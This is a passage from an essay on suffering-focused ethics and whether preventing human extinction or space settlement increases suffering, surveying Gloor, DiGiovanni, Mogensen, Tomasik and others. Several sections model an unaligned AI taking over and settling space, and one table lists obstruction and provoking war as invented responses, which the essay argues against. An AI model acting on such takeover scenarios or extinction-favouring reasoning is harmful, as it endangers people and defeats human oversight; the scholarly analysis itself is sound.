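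Gloor is less hopeful. He guesses that a future with close to the greatest possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than the many kinds of space settlement with much less happiness. He does not trust people to set up a good future merely because it would be in their interest, since they have a poor record of such foresight. Observable events could bear on this disagreement. He might raise the chance of some kind of utopia to 10% of futures with space settlement if, for example, many countries banned factory farming in the next couple of decades or agreed on something far-reaching about AI.

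### How much misery happiness can outweigh

The fourth premise is about moral weights. Consider again the flawed paradise that Gloor describes, in which 99% of beings flourish and 1% live in constant misery. Suppose that each miserable life is as intensely bad as each happy life is good, and let *w* be the number of happy lives needed to make up for one miserable life. For every 100 beings, the total is

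value = 99 − *w*

The future is exactly as good as an empty universe when *w*, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, is 99. Someone who weighs the two equally would value this future at 98 out of a possible 100. Someone with a weight of 100 would consider it slightly worse than an empty universe, and someone with a weight of 1,000 would consider it a catastrophe.

These weights are close to the threshold at which Gloor estimates a moral view becomes downside-focused, which is when it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100, or maybe 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Someone near the lower end of that range would be almost indifferent between the flawed paradise and an empty universe. But Gloor's range concerns which projects should come first in practice, and that also depends on how likely each kind of future is. Someone with a weight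 of 20 might approve of the flawed paradise and still think preventing its misery was more urgent than adding to its happiness.

The break-even weight depends on the proportion of miserable lives and on how intense their suffering is. It would be 9 if 10% of beings suffered, 999 if one in a thousand did, and about ten billion in the future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If the miserable lives were ten times as bad as the happy ones were good, the flawed paradise would break even at a weight of 9.9.

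Nobody knows how the worst possible suffering compares in intensity with the best possible happiness. Many people feel that human suffering can be much more intense than human happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Shulman's evolutionary explanation. Animals quickly get away from whatever hurts them, so a pain has to be intense to teach them much in a short time. A single injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. And an animal that never tired of the pleasure of eating would do nothing else.

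Engineers could leave these limits out of digital minds, so happiness might one day be as intense as suffering. People who judge experiences only by their intensity would then find the fourth premise harder to defend. But Gloor also describes another interpretation, on which no happiness, however intense, has the moral urgency of extreme suffering. On this view, better technology would not solve the problem.

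### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

DiGiovanni argues that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. He begins with an objection to the total view, on which a population's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering. This view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which any world of very happy people is worse than one that replaces them with any larger number of people in terrible suffering, as long as the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

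| World | Who lives there | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 billion people with welfare of 100 each | 1 trillion |
| Second | 100 billion people with welfare of −100 each, and 12 trillion with welfare of 1 each | 2 trillion |

The second world has the higher total, even though it has ten times as many people in torment as the first has in bliss. Giving suffering extra weight does not solve the problem. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, a little over 10,001 trillion barely good lives still give the second world the higher total.

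DiGiovanni finds this very hard to accept. He thinks a world of great happiness and no suffering can't be worse than one with vast numbers of people in torment, no matter who else lives there. He therefore favours views on which nothing can compensate for the most intense suffering. He also thinks the average future in which civilization settles space may resemble a milder version of the second world, with astronomical numbers of miserable beings and many more whose lives are neutral or happy. On the views he favours, such a future is bad however many happy beings it contains.

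In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a similar conclusion follows from premises that seem much less extreme, though he does not endorse the argument. One premise is that enough lives of torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that, however many good lives there are, they would not make up for a large enough number of lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to it.

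For the proof, suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* slightly bad ones, three would be no worse than 3*k*, and so on, which contradicts the first premise. A single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, so a single tortured life also outweighs any number of good lives, no matter how good they are.

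### Replies from symmetric views

People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can reject Mogensen's first premise, but they would then have to say that a large enough number of lives only just not worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of constant agony. That sounds terrible, but they can argue that our intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable, because nobody can really imagine a trillion lives. *Population Ethics*, a defence of the total view, points out that nearly everyone accepts some exchange of quality for quantity. Almost everyone would agree, for instance, that today's world of about 8 billion people is better than a world with a single person who is slightly happier than the present average.

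DiGiovanni answers that the opposite intuitions may be biased too. Creatures that thought life was not worth its suffering would leave fewer descendants, so evolution would favour those that thought it was. This makes intuitions on both sides less trustworthy, but it does not establish which are right.

A stronger reply is that the alternative has even worse consequences. If one tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness, a paradise across many galaxies with one tortured inhabitant is worse than an empty universe. Even a tiny chance of one such life might make the paradise not worth creating. DiGiovanni admits this is very counterintuitive but replies that the total view has a similar problem. If that view allows unlimited happiness, a minute chance of a sufficiently wonderful experience can justify creating any number of lives of pure agony.

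Mogensen agrees that the implications for extinction are the biggest drawback of accepting the argument's conclusion, but he mentions two ways to soften them. The level of suffering that nothing can outweigh might be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. There may also be strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up welfare, such as the value of conserving something that already exists.

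Supporters of DiGiovanni's position often appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Readers tend to sympathize with the few citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the citizens wrong the child, not because no amount of happiness could outweigh the child's suffering. In his version of the story, the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, but helping the child would destroy the city. With these changes, he no longer feels that the happiness of Omelas is too little to justify leaving the child to suffer.

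A person can also reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion without accepting that a settled future would be bad. The second world in the table is especially disturbing because its good lives are barely worth living, whereas 99% of beings in the flawed paradise flourish. A person could hold that only very good lives can make up for torment. DiGiovanni replies that this view still allows a disturbing version of the conclusion, in which the good lives contain intense happiness and almost as much intense suffering. But most people who want to settle space do not hope for lives like that. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a good reason to doubt that we can simply add up welfare, but it doesn't establish how many flourishing lives, if any, would make up for one miserable life.

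### Whether missing lives are a loss

The debate so far assumes that it matters whether future people exist. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved killing people. Philosophers disagree about the state, and Torres sorts their views into three groups.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes, so it would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of future people is an additional loss, perhaps by far the greatest one. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence of people would be better than their continued existence. Most pro-extinctionist philosophers still condemn killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by having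 no children.

The argument about space does not fit an equivalence view, which holds that being extinct is neither good nor bad. On that view, preventing future suffering through extinction is no gain, just as preventing future happiness is no loss. The argument is strongest for someone who thinks we should avoid creating miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. That person would count the 1% who suffer against the flawed paradise without counting the 99% who flourish in its favour.

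### Aversion to risk

Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might think settling space is too great a gamble. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, addresses people who believe the most urgent task is to make a long, happy future more likely. He points out that most ways of doing this also make a long, miserable future more likely, even if by a smaller amount. This is a problem for people who are averse to risk, though not for those who simply maximize expected value.

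Suppose that survival leads to a happy future worth 100 with probability *p* and otherwise to a miserable one worth −100. One kind of risk-averse rule starts from the worst outcome and counts the possible improvement by less than its full probability. If it uses the square of the probability, then

risk-adjusted value = −100 + *p*² × 200

When *p* is 65%, the expected value of survival is +30, but its risk-adjusted value is −15.5, which is worse than an empty universe, whose value is zero. Under this rule, survival is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 71%. Pettigrew argues that morality requires us to be risk-averse, and that under a rule of this kind we should hasten extinction, given the same probabilities and values that would otherwise favour survival.

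Critics question whether we should be so cautious on other people's behalf. People differ in how much risk they will accept, and our choices affect who will exist and therefore what attitudes to risk they will have. Strong risk aversion also doesn't imply that anyone should try to end humanity. In the example, raising *p* from 65% to 75% would make survival worthwhile under the same rule, so a cautious person may do better by trying to make a miserable future less likely.

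## What would follow if humanity did not survive

Even if space settlement would cause a great deal of suffering, human survival increases suffering only if the future would contain less of it without us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz express the long-term value of preventing extinction as a difference:

value of preventing extinction = value of the future with humanity − value of the future without it

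The last term may not be zero. Some people might survive a disaster and rebuild, and if nobody did, another species or an alien civilization might settle the space that humans would have. There may also be suffering elsewhere that only our descendants could relieve.

### Extinction by AI and by other causes

A pandemic or a nuclear war would set technology back, perhaps permanently, whereas an unaligned AI might itself settle space and cause suffering there. Gloor therefore argues that failing to prevent extinction by AI often means failing to prevent astronomical suffering too, and he assesses other causes of extinction separately.

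| Cause of extinction | What remains on Earth | Who might settle space |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic or nuclear war | Many other species | A species that evolves later, or aliens |
| An AI that can maintain itself | The AI and its machines | The AI |
| An AI that cannot survive without people | Many other species | A species that evolves later, or aliens |

An unaligned AI could destroy human civilization and then fail to build its own, because destroying civilization is easier than also running power stations and chip factories afterwards without human help. The researcher Maxime Riché makes this point, and in an illustrative calculation he gives an unaligned AI a 50% chance of creating a spacefaring civilization.

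Suppose that human settlement of space would cause 100 units of suffering and settlement by an unaligned AI would cause 120. If both were certain to settle, preventing extinction by AI would reduce suffering by 20 units. If the AI had only a 50% chance of settling, the expected suffering from it would be 60 units, and preventing extinction would add 40. Preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone would add 100 units if nobody else ever settled space.

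### Recovery after a catastrophe

Most disasters that could kill everyone are far more likely to leave survivors. Gloor estimates that 80 to 93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement. After talking to researchers who had studied the question, he came to think that civilization would probably recover. The population could grow again, and a shortage of fossil fuels would slow technological progress but not necessarily stop it. Civilization might collapse several times, but he thinks an endless cycle of collapse would require an unlikely combination of causes.

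The delay itself would make little difference to the size of the future. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who adds up the welfare of all future people, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Gloor infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make space settlement 10–20% more likely. This step leaves out the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Let *c* be that chance, and let *d* be the chance that a catastrophe only delays settlement. If humanity would otherwise be certain to settle space, then

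increase in the chance of settlement = *c* × (1 − *d*)

If a catastrophe were certain, the increase would be 7 to 20 percentage points, which is close to Gloor's figure. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, the increase is only 0.35 to 1 percentage point. It is smaller still if humanity might never settle space even without a catastrophe.

The correction makes the effect of prevention much smaller, but it does not determine whether prevention increases or reduces suffering. That depends on what a rebuilt civilization would be like. Suppose our present civilization would cause 1 unit of suffering in space and a rebuilt one would cause *k* units. A catastrophe then leads to *d* × *k* units on average, so preventing it reduces suffering only if

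*k* > 1/*d*

With Gloor's estimates of *d*, the threshold is between about 1.08 and 1.25. Preventing a catastrophe would therefore reduce suffering if a rebuilt civilization would cause 25% more suffering than ours, and perhaps even if it would cause only 8% more.

Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilization would more likely than not be worse, though he is not very confident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which is that recent social progress has been unusually good by historical standards and we hardly understand why, so we can't be confident that it would resume after a collapse. Survivors competing for scarce resources might also rush to develop advanced AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing catastrophes short of extinction has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction.

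Christiano is more optimistic. He thinks a successful recovery would preserve most of Earth's potential for good, partly because he expects civilizations that keep reflecting on morality to reach good values. Gloor mentions that a civilization without cheap fossil fuels might take longer to reach our level of technology, and that the extra centuries could make people wiser but could also make them more conformist.

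Gloor tentatively concludes that when these catastrophes are prevented, the harm from making space settlement more likely outweighs the benefit from improving stability and values. By his estimates, this is true only if a rebuilt civilization would be at most slightly worse than ours on average, and nobody can predict the difference that precisely.

He is somewhat more confident in his judgment of measures that only help civilization recover after a collapse. If they had no other effects, he would consider them harmful on a downside-focused view, because they would make settlement more likely and leave it to a civilization that might have worse values. In practice they would have other effects. For example, new ways of producing food after a disaster might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and a civilization that had lost less might rebuild more safely.

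The type of catastrophe also matters. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, Tomasik says he has become less hopeful that work on catastrophic risks benefits people who care only about suffering. This is mainly because some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, have a considerable chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of merely causing chaos. If *d* were 50% for such a threat, preventing it would reduce total suffering only if a rebuilt civilization would cause more than twice as much suffering as ours.

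### Settlement by other civilizations

If humanity died out, some other life on Earth would probably survive. It would have hundreds of millions of years to produce another technological species. Aliens might also reach the space our descendants would have settled.

DiGiovanni gives a condition for when this possibility makes human survival the better outcome for someone who wants less suffering. Suppose that human settlement would cause 1 unit of suffering. If humans die out, others settle the same space with probability *p* and cause *x* times as much suffering. The expected total without humans is then *p* × *x*, so survival reduces suffering only if

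*x* > 1/*p*

If *p* is 0.5, the others must cause more than twice as much suffering as humans would. If *p* is 0.01, they must cause more than 100 times as much.

DiGiovanni notes that even this condition is slightly too favourable to survival, because other civilizations would start later and could not reach as much space. A new species on Earth might need millions of years to develop our level of technology, and aliens might take billions of years to arrive. Let *f* be the fraction of our potential territory that they could still reach, and let *x* now compare the suffering in equal amounts of space. The condition becomes

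*x* > 1/(*p* × *f*)

With *p* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.8, *x* must be greater than 2.5. If the latecomers could reach only 40% of the space, *x* would have to be greater than 5.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to be worse than ours by our standards. The values we would hold after long reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. Some readers of a draft of their article disagreed, and expected their own considered values not to depend on being human.

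Their argument does not imply that others would cause much more suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that other civilizations would produce less good for each unit of bad, but also less of both in total, because most of their goals would have nothing to do with what we care about. Suppose that human settlement produces *h* units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Let *r* be the other civilization's ratio of happiness to suffering divided by ours, and let *a* be its total of happiness and suffering divided by ours. Their assumptions then give

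*x* = *a* × (*h* + 1)/(*r* × *h* + 1)

The table shows the results if *h* is 3.

| Total happiness and suffering compared with ours (*a*) | Ratio of happiness to suffering compared with ours (*r*) | Suffering compared with ours (*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Half | 1.6 times |
| The same | Zero, with no happiness at all | 4 times |
| Half | Half | 0.8 times |
| Half | Zero, with no happiness at all | 2 times |

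When *p* is 0.5, human survival reduces suffering only in the second row and makes no difference in the last. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw a modest conclusion from this part of their argument, that people who expect human settlement to be bad should regard preventing extinction as less harmful than they otherwise would.

Humanity is the only evidence about how spacefaring civilizations might behave, and its record is mixed. DiGiovanni contrasts humanity's growing concern for others with factory farming, genocide and a tendency towards planned aggression that is unusual among primates. Evolution would probably give other intelligent species a desire to spread life similar to that of humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that humans might be worse at coordinating than, for example, intelligent ants, and so more likely to lose control of AI.

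The probability that other civilizations would settle our part of space is just as uncertain. We see no sign of aliens, perhaps because planets like Earth are extremely rare. But some models predict that many civilizations will eventually spread through space. In 2025 Riché used two such models, by Lukas Finnveden and Tristan Cook, to estimate how much of humanity's potential share of space other civilizations would take if we never left Earth. His best guess was 84%, and his conservative estimate was 64%.

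These figures already allow for late arrivals, so they replace *p* × *f* in the condition above. But they also depend on an unusual way of counting the effects of a decision. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us might face the same choices and make the same decisions, and Riché's main estimates count the effects of their decisions as well as ours. This gives more weight to universes with many civilizations, where there are more copies of us and where other civilizations are more likely to take the space we leave empty. The estimates are much lower if we count only the effects of our own decisions.

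| Model | What we count | Share of our space that others would take | Suffering others must cause, compared with humans, for our survival to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook (best guess) | Our decisions and our copies' | 84% | More than 1.2 times |
| Finnveden (conservative) | Our decisions and our copies' | 64% | More than 1.6 times |
| Cook (best guess) | Our decisions only | Probably below 50% | More than 2 times, or higher |
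| Finnveden (conservative) | Our decisions only | Probably below 1% | More than 100 times, or higher |

Riché thinks the shares might be higher because they leave out the chance that another species on Earth will develop a spacefaring civilization. But some stars would burn out before latecomers reached them, which he very roughly estimates would reduce 84% to 79%.

Riché also argues that we know too little to expect other civilizations to do much better or worse than ours with the same resources. If they would cause as much suffering as humans in the same space, and would take 84% of the space we would have used, human survival would still increase suffering, but only by 16% as much as in an otherwise empty universe. Similarly, for people who hope for a good future, Riché estimates that preventing extinction by nuclear or biological weapons could be about 75% less valuable than if no other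 civilization would replace us.

A critic replied that we can influence what humans do in the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that his claim was about how good each civilization is likely to be, not how much we can change it. Both points matter here. If aliens and humans would otherwise be equally bad, and people reduced the suffering that human settlement would cause by a fifth, aliens would be 1.25 times as bad as humans. At Riché's best guess of 84%, this would be enough for human survival to reduce suffering.

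The possibility of other civilizations also makes it more important to distinguish extinction caused by AI from extinction by other causes. If a nuclear war caused human extinction, other civilizations could still settle our part of space, whereas an unaligned AI might claim it first and keep them out. If those civilizations would cause less suffering than the AI, this is another reason to prevent an AI takeover.

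### Relieving suffering elsewhere

The universe may already contain suffering that a surviving humanity could relieve, for example among wild animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider stranger possibilities. For example, we might live in a simulation and be able to affect beings outside it. They think most of the expected benefit comes from opportunities nobody has thought of yet. People in the past often failed to foresee what later generations would care about, including the suffering of wild animals.

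Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who makes a similar argument to people who prioritize preventing suffering. He says that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature on Earth, and that they might be able to take responsibility for a much larger region of space. He concludes that even someone who cares only about suffering should not assume that extinction would be good.

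To estimate the effect of such rescues, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare altruistic efforts with efforts to do the opposite. They make four assumptions, which they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things that we would care about.
- If it does, future agents will use 25% of their altruistic resources to relieve suffering or other bad conditions there.
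- Future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones.
- A unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

DiGiovanni accepts the other assumptions for the sake of argument, but replacing 40 to 1 with his upper limit of 10 to 1 reverses the result.

| Altruistic to opposite spending | Resources that relieve suffering | Resources that create suffering |
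|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 20% × 25% × 90%, or 4.5% | 10% |

Future agents relieve about twice as much suffering as they create at 40 to 1, but create more than twice as much as they relieve at 10 to 1. The two amounts are about equal at 20 to 1, or at 40 to 1 if the chance that the universe already contains such beings is 10% instead of 20%.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound, because there might not be enough suffering elsewhere to use up a quarter of all altruistic resources. The calculation also leaves out new suffering that people cause incidentally while pursuing their own interests. Suppose future agents spend ten times as much on their own interests as on altruistic aims and their opposites combined, and this self-interested spending causes only 1% as much suffering per unit as deliberate cruelty. The self-interested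 spending would still cause about twice as much suffering as the agents relieved.

Gloor thinks failing to relieve astronomical suffering elsewhere is a less plausible danger than creating it, because the observable universe seems to be empty. He adds that our descendants could help on a large scale only if compassionate people or machines controlled the future. An AI with humane values might, for example, bargain with AIs elsewhere for less suffering. DiGiovanni agrees that the possibility of rescue favours human survival, but does not think it likely enough to outweigh the suffering that space settlement might cause.

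### Leaving the decision to future people

Even someone who doubts that settling space would be good might want humanity to survive so that people who may be wiser and better informed can decide later. The value of leaving such a decision open is called option value. Survivors could still choose to stay on Earth, while extinction would probably remove the choice permanently. Bostrom argues that, because we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is "great option value" in preserving our ability to recognize what is valuable and to act on it. The philosopher William MacAskill adds that, if humanity survives, people will always have the option of letting it die out later or, more realistically, of greatly reducing the population.

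The argument works only if future people make better decisions than we would. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, future people would need good values and a good understanding of what space settlement would be like. They would also have to put morality ahead of the economic benefits of expansion and prevent every group from leaving, since a single group could start settling space on its own.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a philosophy master's thesis, divides possible futures by whether people can change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad.

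| | They would want to change course | They would not want to |
|---|---|---|
| They are able to | Option value exists, but the future is probably good anyway | They could use their power to do great harm |
| They are unable to | They may see the danger but be unable to stop it | Nobody prevents a bad future |

People who were wise, powerful and well coordinated would be unlikely to create a terrible future. Gloor makes the same objection, because he expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. Leaving the decision to future people therefore helps least in those cases, which are his main concern.

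Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of space settlement. They suppose that after long reflection we might either prioritize preventing suffering or hold a more balanced view, and that either good or indifferent agents might control the future. They assume that all four combinations are equally likely.

| View we would hold after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
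|---|---|---|
| Priority to preventing suffering | −100 | −10 if they settle space, 0 if they decide not to |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The good agents' ability to stay on Earth raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5 units. It prevents the loss of 10 but not the loss of 100, because indifferent agents would settle space anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07 in a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

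The value of leaving the decision to future people depends on what a person is unsure about. Someone who trusts future people but does not know how much weight to give suffering has a good reason to let them decide, while someone who fears that future people will not care about suffering gains little by doing so.

Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important than it would otherwise be. Even after long reflection, good people would still have some risks of suffering to reduce. They might also discover facts that changed the whole assessment, such as that failing to help beings elsewhere was a greater danger than it now seems. If many people came to value creating happiness after long reflection, this might be a sign that the future would be better by that standard than we now expect.

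He rejects the stronger claim that preventing extinction is a top priority even if an upside-focused view has only a small chance of being right, such as 1–20%. He thinks option value becomes highly relevant only for people who give such views a reasonably large chance of being right.

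## Why suffering-focused writers favour cooperation over opposition

Someone who concludes that preventing extinction or aligning AI would increase expected suffering could respond in at least five ways. The arguments for cooperation count against some of these responses much more than others.

| Response | Invented example | What the arguments imply |
|---|---|---|
| Raising extinction risk | Trying to provoke a war between nuclear powers | Nearly all count against it |
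| Obstructing the work | Spreading false rumours to stop a grant for pandemic prevention | Most count against it |
| Arguing publicly against the work | Writing an essay that asks donors to support something else | They limit how people should argue, not whether they may |
| Declining to help | Giving money to a different cause | None forbids it, unless the person has agreed to help |
| Helping on conditions | Supporting alignment research that also guards against near misses | Most favour it |

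DiGiovanni's essay is an example of the third response. He defends choosing not to work on reducing extinction risk, but rejects any attempt to raise that risk by disruption or violence. Gloor also thinks that downside-focused people should not make extinction more likely and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce future suffering.

### Damage to the cause

DiGiovanni first argues that hostile acts would badly damage the reputation of the cause of reducing suffering, so they would be counterproductive even for someone who considers extinction good in principle. If people came to associate that cause with a wish to end humanity, they would probably stop listening to its supporters about factory farms, digital minds and safer AI.

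Suppose that a campaign of obstruction has a probability *s* of succeeding, and that success would prevent a share *r* of expected future suffering. Suppose also that failure would discredit the movement, which would otherwise have prevented a share *m*. The campaign then does more harm than good if

(1 − *s*) × *m* > *s* × *r*

If *s* is 1% and *r* is 10%, the campaign backfires if the movement could otherwise have prevented about 0.1% of future suffering. These numbers are invented, but a small group opposing something that nearly everyone wants would have little chance of success.

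This argument doesn't apply to obstruction that nobody discovers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik replies that a single slip could ruin a reputation and that deception often shows in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. He thinks it is best to become someone who really wants to help people with other values, whether or not they learn of the help. He admits this may involve "a little bit of faith".

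### Dealing with the same people again

Tomasik's general rule is to help people with other values when the help is cheap for us and valuable to them, and to avoid doing them serious harm for a small gain, unless they prove uncooperative. He illustrates it with two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at a university fair. An hour spent publicizing the fair wins 10 new members for each club. An hour spent on a club's own booth wins 15 for that club and none for its rival. Each club counts a new member of the other as half a loss. The payoffs, with the Emacs club's first, are:

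| | Vi club publicizes the fair | Vi club works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club publicizes the fair | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever its rival does, each club gains 10 points by working on its own booth. But if both do so, each ends up with 7.5 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the clubs can escape it if they expect to meet again next year. Suppose that each helps until the other stops and then never helps again, and that after every fair there is a probability *δ* of another. Helping pays if

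10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 20 + 7.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which is true when *δ* is at least 80%. Researchers, donors and AI companies deal with one another for years, so they often meet this condition.

The reasoning fails for acts after which nobody could retaliate, such as ending humanity or, perhaps, using AI to take control of everything. In the same Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Caspar Oesterheld discusses an argument that might cover such cases, called superrationality. Some decision theorists think people should cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if the other player reasons as they do, because both will then probably make the same choice. Oesterheld doubts that most people reason similarly enough for this to matter much on Earth. But a large enough universe, or a multiverse, may contain many agents who think about decisions exactly as we do but have different values. If we respect other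 values here, those agents are more likely to respect ours elsewhere. He concludes that we should promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection.

This argument applies to secret acts and to acts that nobody would survive to punish. But it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, a very large universe and some concern for what happens in distant parts of it. People who reject any of these need another reason for restraint.

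### A bargain between the two camps

Two people with different values can often each get more of what they want by making a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to his cause if he gives up meat. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but they both think the deal makes the world better.

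In an invented example of how this could work, an upside-focused camp and a suffering-focused camp each score every activity by their own values.

| Activity | Upside-focused camp | Suffering-focused camp |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk work | 10 | −2 |
| Obstruction of that work | −10 | 4 |
| Suffering-risk work | 1 | 3 |

The first camp will do extinction-risk work. If the second camp considers only its own values, it prefers obstruction (worth 4 to it) to suffering-risk work (worth 3). The camps could do better by making a deal.

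| What the camps do | Upside-focused camp | Suffering-focused camp |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk work and obstruction | 0 | 2 |
| Extinction-risk work and suffering-risk work | 11 | 1 |
| The same, but the first camp gives up 1 unit to add 2 for the second | 10 | 3 |

Both camps do better in the last row than in the first. The concession could be, for example, an extra safeguard in an AI design that slightly delays the first camp but greatly reduces the risk of a near miss. If the first camp can give up any amount *x* to add 2*x* for the second, both gain when *x* is between 0.5 and 11.

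The example assumes that obstruction always works. If it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing, it is worth 4*p* to the second camp, which will prefer it to suffering-risk work only when *p* is above 75%. If failure also reduces the camp's payoff by 2 units through lost goodwill, *p* must be above about 83%. For a small movement, suffering-risk work would probably be better even without a concession.

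### How to divide the gains

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, expects stronger groups to get more from such deals, because each side compares an offer with what it could expect to win by fighting. In his example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal advocates, who want to end the suffering in wild nature, compete for control of the future. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the advocates.

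The advocates could begin by removing the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. The first improvements therefore cost the ecologists little. Tomasik represents the best available compromises with the formula

ecologists' value = 100 − (advocates' value)²/100

One standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the compromise that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. Here it gives the advocates about 34 points and the ecologists about 88, so even the weaker side gains 14.

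Not everyone would accept such a deal. Tomasik mentions an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half, because half the matter would make a brain worth only a quarter as much. He thinks such agents are rare. People may also refuse to trade away something they hold sacred, and an offer of money can make them less willing.

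Under the same method, the terms of a deal depend heavily on what would happen without it. In the two-camp example, if the alternative is successful obstruction, the first camp gives up 5.75 units under Nash's solution. If the second camp would do suffering-risk work anyway, the first camp doesn't need to give up anything.

This gives the second camp a reason to make obstruction look more likely than it is. Ord describes the same danger on a small scale, where someone starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people who thought their offers were encouraging bad behaviour would stop making them. The first camp could reduce the danger by paying for useful research on suffering risks instead of paying people not to cause trouble.

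### Whether the parties could trust each other

Ord divides the problem of trust into two parts. Each party needs to know that the other is keeping the agreement and that the other would not have done the same without it. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, but neither can be sure that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Similarly, an AI company might promise a safeguard that it had already planned.

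A bargain about space is especially hard to enforce because people who help humanity survive do their part now, while the safeguards promised in return, for settlers' animals or digital minds, might not matter for centuries. Tomasik warns that making and keeping compromises would be much harder if one group gained complete control and no longer faced opposition.

Distance would make a compromise harder to negotiate and enforce. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster to its centre would take 55 million years, so a round of talks would take 110 million. That might still allow about 10,000 rounds, but distant settlers could destroy any inspectors sent to check on them. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to reach a compromise is before the first probes leave. For the same reason, suffering-focused people should prefer concessions they can check soon, such as research funding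 or a design feature in a current AI system, to promises about distant galaxies.

### Other people's wishes and moral uncertainty

Bargaining gives people a reason to respect others' values, even values they care nothing about. Most people also think that others' lives and wishes matter in themselves. Gloor suggests that morality may include both a duty to respect other people's life goals and an altruistic concern for everyone's welfare. The altruistic part could give priority to suffering, while the duty would count strongly against causing extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay adds that utilitarians have their own reason to care when an act horrifies many people. Tomasik thinks this reason is too weak on its own, because animals and future beings greatly outnumber people alive today.

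Moral uncertainty also favours cooperation. Tomasik notes that we would have held other values with different genes or a different upbringing, and that we may still adopt them. DiGiovanni agrees that moral uncertainty should make strongly suffering-focused people somewhat more supportive of preventing extinction. But it should also make people who weigh happiness and suffering equally less supportive, so it brings the two groups' views closer together without showing that either is right.

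How close depends on the method. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance to the view that happiness and suffering matter equally, and a 20% chance to the view that suffering matters a hundred times as much. If both views value happiness alike, the average weight of suffering is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8

But we could equally assume that both views value suffering alike and disagree about happiness. The average weight of happiness is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.802, so suffering counts only about 1.25 times as much. The advice we get from averaging therefore depends heavily on the choice of units, which the two views don't settle.

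Gloor gives more weight to another method, an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. If a suffering-focused view had a fifth of the seats, its delegates could probably win safeguards against terrible futures, but the other delegates would never agree to end humanity.

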